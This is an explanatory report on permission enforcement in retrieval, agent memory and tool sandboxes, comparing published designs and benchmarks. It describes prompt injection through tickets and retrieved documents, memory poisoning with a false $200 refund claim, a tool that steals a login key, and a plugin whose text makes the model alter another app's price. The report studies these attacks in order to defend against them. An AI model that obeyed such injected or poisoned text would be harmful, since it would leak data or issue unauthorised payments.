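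In tests with one role per query, VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. It took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes to organise a million vectors, but a simplified version took less than four seconds and searched almost as fast. These are the designers' own measurements. Han and colleagues also found that a shared index with filtering is more efficient for people who may read a large part of the collection, so a company might use both VEDA and a shared index.

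### After access is revoked

Suppose Ana moves off a project and the file system removes her from the project folder's access list. The index keeps its own copy of that list, and the copy is wrong until the next update. If the software checks for changes at regular intervals and processes them at once, a change waits half an interval on average and a full interval at worst. *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) measured this delay for new content with a check every two seconds. The average was 0.9 seconds and the longest was just over two. By the same reasoning, a company that copies permissions once a night would leave Ana with access for 12 hours on average and up to 24.

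Late revocations are also harder to notice than late grants, because they don't block anyone who might complain.

Updating the list promptly may not be enough if the index takes time to apply the change. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) tested how quickly a vector database could hide documents withdrawn as malicious. On Milvus Lite, a small version of the Milvus database, about 29% to 48% of searches immediately after the update still returned a hidden document when the filtering happened inside the index. No searches did when the results were filtered afterwards. A revoked permission stored in the same way could take effect late for the same reason, though the experiment didn't test users' permissions.

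With separate indexes, HoneyBee only has to change the routing table when a user leaves a role. Adding several roles made its searches slower than they would have been with freshly built partitions, but deleting roles had little effect. In a shared index, removing a role's vectors can break the links that searches follow, and Han and colleagues warn that this may force a complete rebuild.

A live check avoids relying on a copied list. After the search, the software checks with the source system that Ana may currently read each passage's file, which adds a delay. If each request takes 50 milliseconds, checking 200 candidates one after another takes ten seconds, while checking ten takes half a second.

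| Method | How forbidden text can get through | Speed | Storage | After revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | The copied permissions are wrong or late | Good if the index is designed for filtering | One index and the lists | Wrong until the index applies the change |
| Filter after the search | The same, or the application skips the filter | Poor for people who may read little | One index and the lists | As current as the lists it uses |
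| Separate indexes | A document or a user is assigned to the wrong index | Usually the fastest | Several copies of shared documents | Wrong until the index or routing changes |
| Live check at the source | The source's own permissions are wrong | One extra request per file | No copied lists needed | Correct at the moment of the check |

The methods work better together. Ana's company can use copied permissions to find a few dozen likely passages quickly, then check permissions in the source system for only the best ones. The live check catches recent revocations, though it can't recover documents that outdated copied permissions excluded from the search. If the source system doesn't respond, the software should withhold the passage.

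### Checking before the text reaches the model

All these checks have to finish before the orchestrator adds a passage to the context. It is riskier to retrieve everything relevant and instruct the model to reveal only what the user may know, as some companies are tempted to do. A user may get around the instruction by rephrasing the question, and a prompt injection in a retrieved document may override it. The model could also follow the instruction and still let the finance memo affect its advice to Ana.

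*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model generates once it has the text. Mouzouni cites his own earlier experiments, in which prompts that reframed an agent's goal led to exploitation rates of 38% to 40%, even though explicit rules prohibited the behaviour. Those experiments show that written prohibitions can fail, but they did not test whether agents withhold documents.

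In some systems, the check has to come even earlier. If Ana asks about "the Meier case" and two records match, the agent may ask her which one she means. If one is a customer's complaint and the other is an employee's disciplinary case, offering her the choice would disclose that the disciplinary case exists. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends applying permissions before the system selects which matches to show, and enforcing them outside the language model. For databases, it separates permissions for the person or thing in the question, for the business area, and for individual fields, so Ana could read a customer's address but not the customer's bank details.

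Even when filtering works correctly, a model can combine permitted documents to infer something that none of them states. *Permit* (2026) raises this objection to rules that apply only to documents or fields, and proposes controlling how the model uses information while it generates text. Such control can supplement the filter, but it can't justify giving the model text that the user isn't allowed to read.

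Permission to retrieve a document may also differ from permission to repeat it. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives the example of a licensed library whose subscribers may search copyrighted books, but whose operator must stop the model from reproducing whole chapters. The operator therefore has to check the model's output as well as access to the books.

### The permission model in Context Kubernetes

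Mouzouni's *Context Kubernetes* (April 2026) attaches permissions to the text and sets separate limits for the agent. It is named after Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Administrators describe the sources, roles and update rules in a file, and a program repeatedly checks the system against that file and corrects any differences.

The smallest piece of knowledge is a context unit, which consists of its content, type, metadata, version, embedding and a set *π* of roles that may read it. A search may return a unit *u* to an agent *a* only if:

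role(*a*) ∈ *π*(*u*)

The unit must also be recent enough, and the returned units together must fit within a length limit. The role condition doesn't depend on the task, so if Ana's role lets her read the absence list for shift planning, an agent looking up refund terms could retrieve it too.

A second rule concerns the agent's rights *P<sub>a</sub>* and those of its user, *P<sub>u</sub>*:

*P<sub>a</sub>* ⊂ *P<sub>u</sub>*

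The agent's permissions are a strict subset of the user's, so the user can always do at least one thing that the agent can't. The agent's permitted actions fall into three tiers. The first is reading and drafting, which the agent can do freely. Actions in the second tier, such as sending an internal message, need a click in the agent's interface. The third tier covers the most serious actions, such as signing a contract. These need a second proof of identity and approval through a separate channel that the agent can neither read nor write. Actions outside the three tiers, such as dismissing an employee, are forbidden to the agent. Mouzouni compared the third tier with the published designs of four large companies' agent platforms and found that none met all of the tier's conditions.

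The tests used an invented consulting firm with ten employees, 12 files and 200 queries. They compared four ways of retrieving documents:

| Method | Leaks | Attack scenarios blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No permissions | 375 | 0 of 5 |
| Search, then filter by access list | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| Choose a department's files, then apply the user's role | 295 | 4 of 5 |
| Full Context Kubernetes | 307 | 5 of 5 |

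The full system leaked more than a plain access-list filter. Mouzouni attributes this to a feature that lets one department's agent get text from another department, which makes answers more complete but widens access. Mouzouni also claims "zero unauthorized context deliveries", based on a separate set of seven test cases. Both results can be right only if the system's own rules allowed many of the 307 leaks. The problem would then be the rules, which a company adopting the design would have to examine closely. Mouzouni recommends access-list filtering as the minimum for any enterprise.

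Only the full system blocked an email containing confidential prices. It did so by requiring the strongest form of approval for sending any email, not by detecting the prices. Under the paper's sample settings, Ana's ordinary reply to her customer would need the same approval.

An automated check of a formal model covered 4.6 million states and found no case in which the system served expired text or kept working without its permission engine. The check did not cover the strict-subset rule. Mouzouni wrote a separate specification for that rule but had not yet checked it. One person designed the system, the data and the experiments, and no organisation had used the system.

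### Who may add documents

Ana's customer can put text into one ticket and affect the agent that handles it, but someone who can edit the knowledge base can influence the agent of every employee who searches it, for as long as the edit remains. The edit doesn't need to contain a hidden instruction. If an employee changes the refund period in a support article from 30 days to 60, every agent that retrieves the article will probably promise 60 days. The read check won't help, because everyone in support is allowed to read the article.

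Sharing a file can have the same effect. In many companies, any employee can share a document with a colleague. If the index includes shared files, Ana's agent may retrieve a file that someone shared with her, although she never asked for it. The agent's permission to read a file therefore doesn't show that the file is reliable. For refund terms, the company could restrict the search to a folder that only the support manager can publish to.

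*AuthorityLens* (2026) separates four kinds of rights over a collection of indexed documents: querying it; inserting, updating and removing records; granting or revoking access; and creating or deleting the whole collection. Ana's agent needs only the right to query. The connector needs to insert, update and remove records, but it shouldn't be able to change the source files or grant anyone access. *AuthorityLens* also specifies what should happen after each operation. For example, after someone revokes a user's permission, a new query by that user must fail, while the documents and everyone else's permissions stay the same.

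The company also needs a way to remove a bad document without losing too many good ones. In the tests for *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, removing everything from the same source caught all the malicious documents, but collateral removal was about 83%. Removing only the batch that had arrived together reduced this to about 43%, and tracing the exact items reduced it to zero, again without missing a malicious document. Exact removal requires a record of which document each passage came from and an alert that identifies the bad document.

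## Permissions on the agent's memory

Ana's company can restrict who publishes to its knowledge base, but the agent writes its own memory, usually without review. A support article normally has one subject and one owner, while a memory entry may combine Ana's request, a customer's message and a passage from an HR file, all reworded by a model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways that text gets into lasting memory: a user tells the agent to remember something, the agent summarises a conversation, the agent records what it observed, or another agent passes the text on. A person chooses what to keep only in the first case.

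### Working context, session memory and long-term memory

| Kind | What it holds for Ana | How long it lasts | Who should write to it | Who should read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | Her request, the ticket and the refund terms | One run of the model | The orchestrator | The model, for this step |
| Session memory | Earlier tool results and the draft reply | Until the task ends | The orchestrator and the agent on this task | That agent, and sub-agents for the parts they need |
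| Long-term memory | Her preference for short summaries, notes on customers | Until someone deletes it or it expires | The agent, after a check on each entry | Agents acting for a user who may currently read the entry's sources |

If the system deletes the working context and session memory when a task ends, an error in them can't affect later tasks. Long-term memory is riskier because it persists between tasks. OpenAI advises companies to review any durable effects of a task when it finishes, and a new entry in long-term memory is one such effect.

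When an agent stores less in memory, there is less to review. The design in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) stores settings, generated code and version records, but not transcripts, the model's reasoning or logs of tool calls. Owners control a shared workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can load and query it without changing the original.

### How a false claim becomes a fact

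Suppose the customer adds a false sentence to ticket 4127, claiming that an employee has already approved a $200 refund. The agent emails the refund terms as Ana asked, then stores the note "This customer has an approved refund of $200." A week later, Ana is on leave and the company assigns the case to Carla, another support employee, who asks the agent to settle the customer's open requests. The agent retrieves the note and proposes the refund. Carla may read notes on the case and may issue refunds, so a check on her permissions would allow both steps.

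An agent's stored note can repeat a customer's claim without recording that the customer is its only source. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Agents relied less on these claims after the researchers edited the notes.

A safer write would go as follows:

1. The orchestrator checks that this type of task may store this type of entry.
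2. It fills in the agent, the user and the task from its own records, as it does for a tool call.
3. It records where the content came from, and rejects wording that turns a claim into a fact.
4. It works out who may read the entry from the permissions on its sources, as with other labelled data.
5. It sets an expiry date.
6. It saves personal preferences in Ana's private store and case notes in a store for that case.

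The entry would then look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | The customer claims that an employee approved a $200 refund |
| Writer | The support agent, acting for Ana |
| Source | The customer's message in ticket 4127 (untrusted) |
| Readers | Anyone who may currently read ticket 4127 |
| Expiry | When the ticket closes, or after 30 days if that is sooner |

When Carla's session needs the customer's history, a second set of checks applies:

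1. The orchestrator takes Carla's identity from her login and searches only entries whose sources she may read now.
2. It removes entries that have expired or that a later entry has replaced.
3. It adds the remaining entries to the context with their source labels, so the model receives this note as the customer's text.
4. If the model proposes a refund, the orchestrator looks for an approval in the refund system. It finds none and blocks the call.

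The last check would stop the payment even if the note had lost its careful wording. Surapani and colleagues include memory entries in their provenance graph, so after a week in storage the note still counts as the customer's words, and the customer has no authority to approve a refund.

An expiry date helps only when someone can predict how long an entry will stay true. Ana's preference for short summaries may last for years, but a note on refund terms could be wrong tomorrow if the policy changes. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes agents that retrieve memories that are relevant but that their team has since overruled, and proposes a system that updates conflicting entries and prioritizes the valid ones.

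### Sharing memory while permissions change

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) finds that multi-agent frameworks usually either share all memory, which exposes private information, or give each agent its own store, which prevents agents from using what others have learned. It calls access control lists for memory a "natural but unexplored solution", but *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already described a related design.

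Their system has a private store for each user and a shared store. Every entry keeps a fixed record of the user and agents that contributed to it, the resources they used and the time. Two sets of permissions can change at any moment: which agents each user may call, and which resources each agent may access. When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, it may read a memory *m* only if:

*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*)

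*A*(*m*) is the set of agents that contributed to the memory, and *A*(*u*, *t*) is the set that the user may call now. *R*(*m*) is the set of resources used to create the memory, and *R*(*a*, *t*) is the set that the serving agent can access now.

Suppose Ben asks a finance agent about refund losses, and the system shares the answer. Ana may call only the support agent, so the first condition hides the answer from her. If the company later lets her call the finance agent too, that agent can show her the answer, but the support agent still can't because it has no access to the finance files.

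The rule does not check whether Ana herself may read the finance files. Under it, any user who may call an agent may also receive whatever that agent has read. If every employee used one agent with the old service account's access, both conditions would always hold and the rule would filter nothing. The company would need a third condition that compares *R*(*m*) with the user's own rights. The formula also covers both stores, so the software has to exclude other users' private entries separately.

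Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the design with simulated users. In one test, five users shared six specialist agents. Accuracy averaged above 90% with shared memory, slightly higher than with separate memories. Sharing memory also reduced the agents' calls to their resources by up to 61% when half the questions overlapped. In another test, they granted permissions step by step and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and fell accordingly, and users reached only the agents and resources that their current permissions allowed. These tests measure efficiency and ordinary use, not resistance to an attacker. The researchers also warn that the system's language models could occasionally breach a policy.

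*AIM* (2026), a later design, puts the permission check in the search index, so a search cannot return another user's private memories, whatever the model does.

A deployed memory service may enforce its access rules on one path but not another. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, by storing entries for particular agents or groups and trying to read them from outside. Of 164 searches that should not have returned an entry, 72 did. A separate test found no leaks in 80 searches by agents outside the writer's group, so that test alone would have missed the problem.

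A different fault affected requests that fetched an entry directly by its identifier. The service identified the agent but then checked only that the entry belonged to the agent's customer organisation, so an agent restricted to its own group could read another group's entry. The operator fixed this the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts failed.

MemClaw also had trouble with corrections. When it accepted two contradictory entries, it correctly replaced the older one in all 90 cases. But a filter for near-duplicates had already rejected 206 of the 400 entries in that test, partly because the test texts were so similar. "The refund is approved" and "the refund is not approved" are also nearly identical, so a filter like this could discard Ana's correction and keep the false claim.

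According to Neo4j's product documentation page *Cross-agent memory sharing*, not every memory method enforces the user identifier, and one search function accepts a session identifier but does not filter by it. A developer who passes in a session identifier might reasonably assume that it limits the results.

### What access control costs in useful answers

*GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark for assistants shared by many people, set in a hospital, an office, a school and a household. It has 2,218 test questions and 91 long conversations with an average of about 13 participants. Some questions come from people who should get an answer, others from people who should not, and the rest ask about information that someone has told the assistant to forget. The table gives results for GPT-5.4.

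| Method | Medical: correct answers to permitted questions | Medical: access failures | Office: correct answers to permitted questions | Office: access failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary search | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Search with the access policy | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 38.1% | 28.1% | 40.3% | 16.4% |

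Adding the access policy to the search more than halved failures in the medical setting, but also cut correct answers by over two-fifths. In the office setting, it reduced failures without that loss. Putting the whole history in the context produced the most correct answers in both settings, but the assistant still failed on a third of the office questions it should have refused.

The failure rates overstate actual leaks because they include responses that took the wrong formal action without revealing anything. Participants also change permissions in ordinary conversation, which makes the test harder than enforcing permissions that a company system keeps in a database. Many failures came from indirect questions. In one case, a relative asked whether a chart was about dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection, and a memory system confirmed the diagnosis in an answer it had marked as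 redacted.

### When a user loses access

Suppose Ana's agent summarised ten project documents last month, and she has since left the project. Blocking her access to the documents is not enough if she can still retrieve the summary. Under Rezazadeh and colleagues' rule, the system checks the summary's sources against current permissions at every read. If Ana has lost access to any agent or resource used to create the summary, she can no longer retrieve it, and nobody has to search for copies. Colleagues who still have access to all of those agents and resources can keep using the summary, even though Ana's session created it.

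This works only if each new entry inherits the sources of every memory the agent read while writing it. Otherwise the agent could answer from a stored summary without opening the original documents, then save that answer without recording those documents as sources.

The rule also hides more than necessary, because losing access to one source hides the whole summary. If Ana has a 2% chance of losing access to each of the ten documents in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance that she loses the summary is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. Deleting only the sentences about the lost document is unreliable, since that document may have influenced the other sentences. The company can instead generate a new summary from the nine remaining documents, which takes another model call.

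Deleting information for everyone is harder than hiding it from one person, because the system has to find everything derived from it. Margalit and colleagues built 50 chains of four entries, each linked to the one before, and traced every chain back to its original writer. Their test software supplied the links, so the test shows that the service preserved them but not that an agent would record them correctly. Some systems store memory as numbers inside a model instead of as text, so an auditor can't simply read an entry alongside its sources.

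Deleting an entry may not be enough if entries derived from it remain. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Restoring a backup can also bring back an entry that a user asked the company to delete, so the company has to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after each restore.

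In *GateMem*'s school setting, GPT-5.4 failed 32.8% of the deletion tests with ordinary search and 7.8% with the whole history in its context. Assistants often failed when someone guessed the deleted detail and asked them to confirm it with a yes or no. The benchmark scores only the answers, so a system could pass even if the deleted text remained in its database.

### Memory poisoning

The false refund claim is a simple case of memory poisoning, in which someone gets harmful content into an agent's memory so that it affects later work. The attacker doesn't need write access, because a web page or ticket that the agent summarises may be enough. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) finds that agents that resist attacks within a single interaction can still be vulnerable when the content stays in their session context, memory or saved skills. Saved skills were the most vulnerable overall.

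A check on Carla's request alone would miss such an attack, because the request is harmless and the hostile text arrived a week earlier. Expiry dates limit how long the text can do damage, but Lin and colleagues describe attacks in which later memory updates renew the harmful content. If the agent rewrites notes whenever it uses them, each new version should therefore keep the original expiry date and source label.

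The strictest defence is to store nothing that came from an outsider. Ana's agent would lose the false refund claim, but also the customer's preference to be phoned after five. Rejecting only suspicious text keeps more useful information, but depends on a detector that makes mistakes. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, tested a detector that halted the agent whenever a tool result looked like an injection. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attack, the agent completed 37% on average with the detector and 84% without it. A detector that rejected individual memory entries would probably prevent fewer tasks from being completed, since the agent could continue working.

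The company can avoid most of this drawback by storing outsiders' claims but limiting what the agent does because of them. The agent can act on a preferred phone time immediately, because little harm follows if it is wrong. It should confirm a claim about money with the refund system, which takes one extra lookup. A person should review saved skills before the agent reuses them, because they contain procedures that it will follow.

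### Persistent and short-lived agents

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the agent that remembers the user away from outside text. Their design, AgentSandbox, handles a task in four stages:

1. A persistent agent, which holds the user's profile and history, receives the request. It has no direct contact with outside services.
2. A component called the data minimizer selects the stored information that the task needs.
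3. A new, short-lived agent receives only that information and works with the outside tools. A firewall checks every message it exchanges with them against fixed formats and rules.
4. A response filter checks the result before passing it to the persistent agent, and the system discards the short-lived agent.

For ticket 4127, the short-lived agent would receive the ticket number and Ana's preference for short summaries, but not her shift-planning notes, so an instruction in the ticket couldn't make the agent reveal them.

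The selection is less certain than the separation because the data minimizer and response filter follow prompts that the system refines automatically, balancing privacy against task success. Only the firewall's rules stay fixed. A mistake in selection could release too much data or withhold something the short-lived agent needs. The false refund claim could also pass the response filter, since it looks like an ordinary fact about the case. Limiting the result to, for example, whether the agent sent the email and to whom would exclude the claim.

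In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, between 27% and 74% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the area of work. With AgentSandbox, the range was 1% to 7%. Without an attack, the agent with AgentSandbox completed 82.0% of tasks, compared with 83.8% for the unprotected one. The drop was larger in the banking tests under attack, where the completion rate fell from 78% to 67%.

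The main comparison used one style of attack and didn't test memory across sessions. Its results support giving each task's agent less data, but they don't show whether discarding that agent protects the persistent one from poisoning. Researchers would have to test this by planting a false claim in one task and checking whether the persistent agent acts on it in another.

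## Sandboxing tools and plugins

A sandbox restricts what a script can do while it runs. Without one, a script that an access check has allowed to start can open files, launch other programs and connect to the network with whatever rights its machine provides. Giving a short-lived agent only the data it needs doesn't restrict those rights.

### A script for a customer's attachment

Ana had no right to use the script tool for her original request. Suppose the company now lets support staff run scripts to analyse attachments, but only in a sandbox. The customer has added a spreadsheet of 300 orders to ticket 4127, and Ana asks the agent for the total value of the late ones. The model outputs a short Python script, which the orchestrator handles as follows:

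1. It creates an empty sandbox, copies the spreadsheet into a folder that the script can only read, and adds an empty folder for results.
2. It gives the sandbox no network connection and puts no passwords, tokens or keys in it.
3. It limits the script to one minute, 500 MB of memory and ten processes.
4. It runs the script, which writes the total and the order numbers to the results folder.
5. It checks that the result has the expected format and labels it as an outsider's data, because the customer supplied the numbers.
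6. It deletes the sandbox.

If the script tries to delete the company's ticket archive, it fails because the archive isn't in the sandbox. The script can't upload the spreadsheet or use Ana's mail token, and an endless loop stops after a minute. These limits hold whether the model made a mistake or followed an instruction that the customer hid in a cell.

Leaving out one restriction can weaken the others. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested a malicious tool that tried to read a private login key and send it to an outside address. With no restrictions, the tool did both. It could still read the key when the researchers blocked its network access, but not when they also restricted its file access. Blocking the network alone isn't enough for an agent, because a tool can return what it has read as its result, and the agent may have another tool that sends mail.

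Some scripts have to change files, for example to correct a spreadsheet. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can store a program's changes separately from the original files. When the program ends, the user can preview the changes, then keep or discard them.

### What the code shares with the host

Programs open files, start processes and send data through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxing methods differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls and how many of them reach the host, the machine running the sandbox.

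With operating-system rules, the script runs as an ordinary process, but the host's kernel blocks certain system calls. Sandlock works this way. The kernel enforces any rule that can be fixed in advance, such as which folders the script may read, and a separate supervisor program handles decisions that depend on run-time values, such as a server's address. Sandlock needs no administrator rights, and it refuses to start on a version of Linux that lacks the features it requires.

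A container gives the script its own view of files and processes but uses the host's kernel. gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that runs between the script and the host's kernel. It handles most of the script's system calls itself and makes a smaller range of calls to the host. This improves isolation, but gVisor slows some software and is incompatible with other software. A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own complete kernel and uses the processor's hardware support to stay separate from the host. Firecracker is a widely used program for running microVMs.

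With WebAssembly, a developer compiles the tool into a portable instruction format, and a runtime executes it inside an existing process. The compiled module has its own memory and can open a file or a connection only through functions the runtime provides. This suits small plugins written for WebAssembly but is less convenient for Ana's script, because many Python packages contain compiled code that developers must first adapt.

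| Method | Shared with the host | Approximate start-up time | What a flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | The host, if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel | 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | The host and its other containers |
| User-space kernel | The part of the kernel that the intermediary program uses | 200 ms (gVisor) | The intermediary, and the host through the calls it can still make |
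| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the program that runs the machine | 100 ms (Firecracker) | Only that machine if the flaw is in its own kernel, or the host if it is in the program that runs it |
| WebAssembly | The process that contains the runtime, and the kernel | Not in this comparison | That process, with all its rights |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock. Their figures for the other systems are round numbers, so they are best read as approximate.

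Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the host's kernel five products used in May 2026. They ran the same Python job 100 times in each and counted the kinds of system call that reached the host. The container product made 62 kinds, gVisor 41, and the three microVM products 25, 13 and 8. Fewer kinds of call leave fewer places where a flaw in the host's kernel could matter. The container also reported the same kernel version as the host, as expected when the two share a kernel.

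However, the type of sandbox doesn't fully determine how much of the kernel a product exposes. The researchers also counted how many of 14 sensitive kernel features were reachable from each product. The count was 5 for gVisor, 11 for the container and between 7 and 12 for the microVMs. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, but the container's count falls within the microVM range, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the types separate cleanly on every architectural measure. The microVMs also differed in how they filtered system calls. One product had no filter, while the one built on Firecracker allowed at most 55 kinds of call.

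Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to give an overall ranking. They assume that one company runs untrusted code on its own machines. They exclude the further risks of running many customers' code on shared hardware, such as one customer inferring another's data from timing.

### Start-up time and missing packages

A coding agent may run dozens of commands a minute. If it runs 50, each in a new sandbox that takes 300 milliseconds to start, it spends 15 seconds of that minute waiting. The wait falls to 5 seconds if each sandbox starts in 100 milliseconds, and to 0.3 seconds if each starts in 6 milliseconds. The orchestrator can avoid most of the delay by using one sandbox for a whole task, but files left by one command can then affect the next, so the company should still create a new sandbox for each customer's data.

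Loading software packages usually takes longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three common Python packages and had nothing stored on the machine. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the packages.

Their remedy is a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with packages already loaded. In a separate test with one package at a time, restoring a snapshot took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, compared with 2.74 to 7.28 seconds to load the package from disk in its original form. Sivaraman and colleagues estimate the time before a script can start, in seconds, as:

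*T* = 0.32 + 0.0031 × *M* + *L*

*M* is the snapshot's size in megabytes, and *L* is the time needed to load any packages that the snapshot lacks. Suppose a package is 100 MB and takes two seconds to load. Including it adds 0.31 seconds to every start but saves two seconds whenever a script needs it, so it is worth including if more than about one script in six uses it.

Readie, the system built on this idea, keeps a set of small snapshots and chooses the one with the lowest expected time for each script. Its reported start-up was 3 to 22 times as fast as that of existing methods using the same storage. Readie creates a fresh container from the snapshot for each script and destroys it afterwards, so scripts don't share data through the container.

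An agent's package needs are hard to predict. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first step. A sandbox with no network connection can't download missing packages, so the company can prepare a larger set in advance, run its own package store, or open a connection only while the agent installs software. Sandlock supports the third option because the software that controls the agent can detect when a job moves from installing packages to running code, and then withdraw network access.

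### Limiting network destinations and credentials

Ana's first script needed no network connection. If some orders are in other currencies, a second script has to get exchange rates from an outside service. The company can allow connections to that service's IP address or domain name, or it can allow only particular requests, such as reading the page of current rates.

Rules based on numerical addresses are the least precise. Wang and Zheng point out that one address can host both the service a program needs and an endpoint that an attacker controls, so they let Sandlock's rules specify the type of request and the path on the server. But encryption hides those details from the proxy, the program that checks the traffic. To enforce such rules on an encrypted connection, the sandbox has to trust a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. The proxy then handles everything the script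 sends, including any passwords, so it needs strong protection itself.

Sandlock and AgentBound both look up the IP addresses of permitted domains when the sandbox starts. Sandlock keeps those addresses fixed, so nobody can redirect an approved domain to another server during the run. If the service moves to a new address, a tool that runs for weeks could lose its connection and need a restart.

The exchange-rate service doesn't need the customer's orders, so the company can divide the work between three sandboxes:

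1. The first reads the spreadsheet and outputs only a list of currency codes. It has no network connection.
2. The second receives the codes and gets the rates. It can't open the spreadsheet.
3. The third receives the spreadsheet and the rates and calculates the total. It also has no network connection.

Wang and Zheng propose this kind of division for tasks that combine private data, untrusted text and outside communication. The orchestrator has to check that the first sandbox's output is a list of currency codes, because the script could otherwise put customer data in the output.

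If the exchange-rate service requires a key, a credential broker can keep it out of the model's context, but a script that received the key directly could still copy it into a file or a result. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a microVM that contains only a placeholder for the key. A proxy outside the machine replaces the placeholder with the real key in one specified field of a request to an approved server. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder or the key anywhere else and removes the key from replies. The script never holds the key, but it can still make any request that the key and the proxy's rules allow.

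### What coding agents restrict by default

Developers often run coding agents on their own computers, where the agents' commands may have access to private files and login keys. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven such systems in July 2026 and found large differences between them.

Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that applies operating-system rules and restricts network access, but the user has to turn it on. According to *Tracekit Box*, the underlying software, Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, uses a proxy to filter connections by domain. Without the sandbox, the main control is Claude Code's permission mode. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes modes ranging from approval of every tool call to fully autonomous work. Approval can prevent a command from starting, but it doesn't restrict what the command does once it is running.

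According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenAI's Codex had the most substantial sandboxing of the eleven systems. Codex uses the operating system's own features, such as processes with reduced rights on Windows, and avoids the overhead of containers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a cloud version of this approach, in which each task has its own copy of the files, network restrictions and limits on computing resources.

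A cloud sandbox of this kind also makes mistakes easier to undo. If the agent deletes a folder there, it deletes only a copy, and the developer can reject the result. A local sandbox protects files outside the project, but the agent may be working on the only copy of the project files.

Sandboxes are far from standard in the other systems. Aider and OpenClaw run commands directly on the user's machine. OpenCode relies on its policy rules alone, while Hermes leaves confinement to whichever of six outside environments the user selects. OpenCode and Hermes each have more than half a million lines of code, so small projects aren't the only ones without a built-in sandbox.

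Sandboxes can also interfere with ordinary work, which gives developers a reason to turn them off. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM products for coding agents on macOS with 23 tasks that a developer might expect to work. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own system, each passed 19, and the other three passed 12.

### Keeping plugins apart

Confining each tool's code doesn't stop one tool from influencing another through the model, because the descriptions and results of all the tools usually enter the same context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compare fares from two ride-hailing apps. One app's text instructs the model to add $10 to the other's price. In an ordinary agent, the model did so, although neither app had access to the other's code or data.

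IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own instance of a language model, also gives each its own memory and a separate process. A request goes through the following steps:

1. A central hub receives the request, and its model selects the tools and the data they need.
2. The hub passes the request and the data to the first tool's compartment, with the user's permission.
3. If that tool needs help from another, its compartment applies to the hub, which returns the fixed formats for the request and the reply.
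4. Ordinary code, not a language model, checks each message against its format and passes it on. The user has to agree to the collaboration, the request and the reply, unless an earlier permission covers them.
5. The first compartment completes the task and returns the result through the hub.

In the fare comparison, each app reports its price from its own compartment, and a separate compartment with no app in it compares the prices. One app's instruction to add $10 to the other app's price therefore has no effect.

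Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT with GPT-4 and 1,598 attacks. On average, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded against an agent without isolation. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, and each request carried a warning, so an attack could succeed only if the user ignored the warning.

The same researchers found no loss of function compared with the unprotected agent, and for about three-quarters of requests the delay was under 30%. Ji and colleagues got much worse results when they compared IsolateGPT with an unprotected agent and with SEAgent, their own defence:

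| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Legitimate tasks flagged by IsolateGPT | Average time, unprotected | Average time, IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 54% | 5% | 10.8 s | 22.0 s |
| Two | 79% | 37% | 18% | 10.4 s | 34.1 s |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 6% | 15.5 s | 64.4 s |

In their introduction, Ji and colleagues summarise this as a fall of up to 34% in task success and a false-positive rate of up to 20%. The 34% figure matches the percentage-point gap between IsolateGPT and SEAgent on two-tool tasks, but the fall compared with the unprotected agent was 42 points. The highest false-positive rate in the detailed results was 18.3%.

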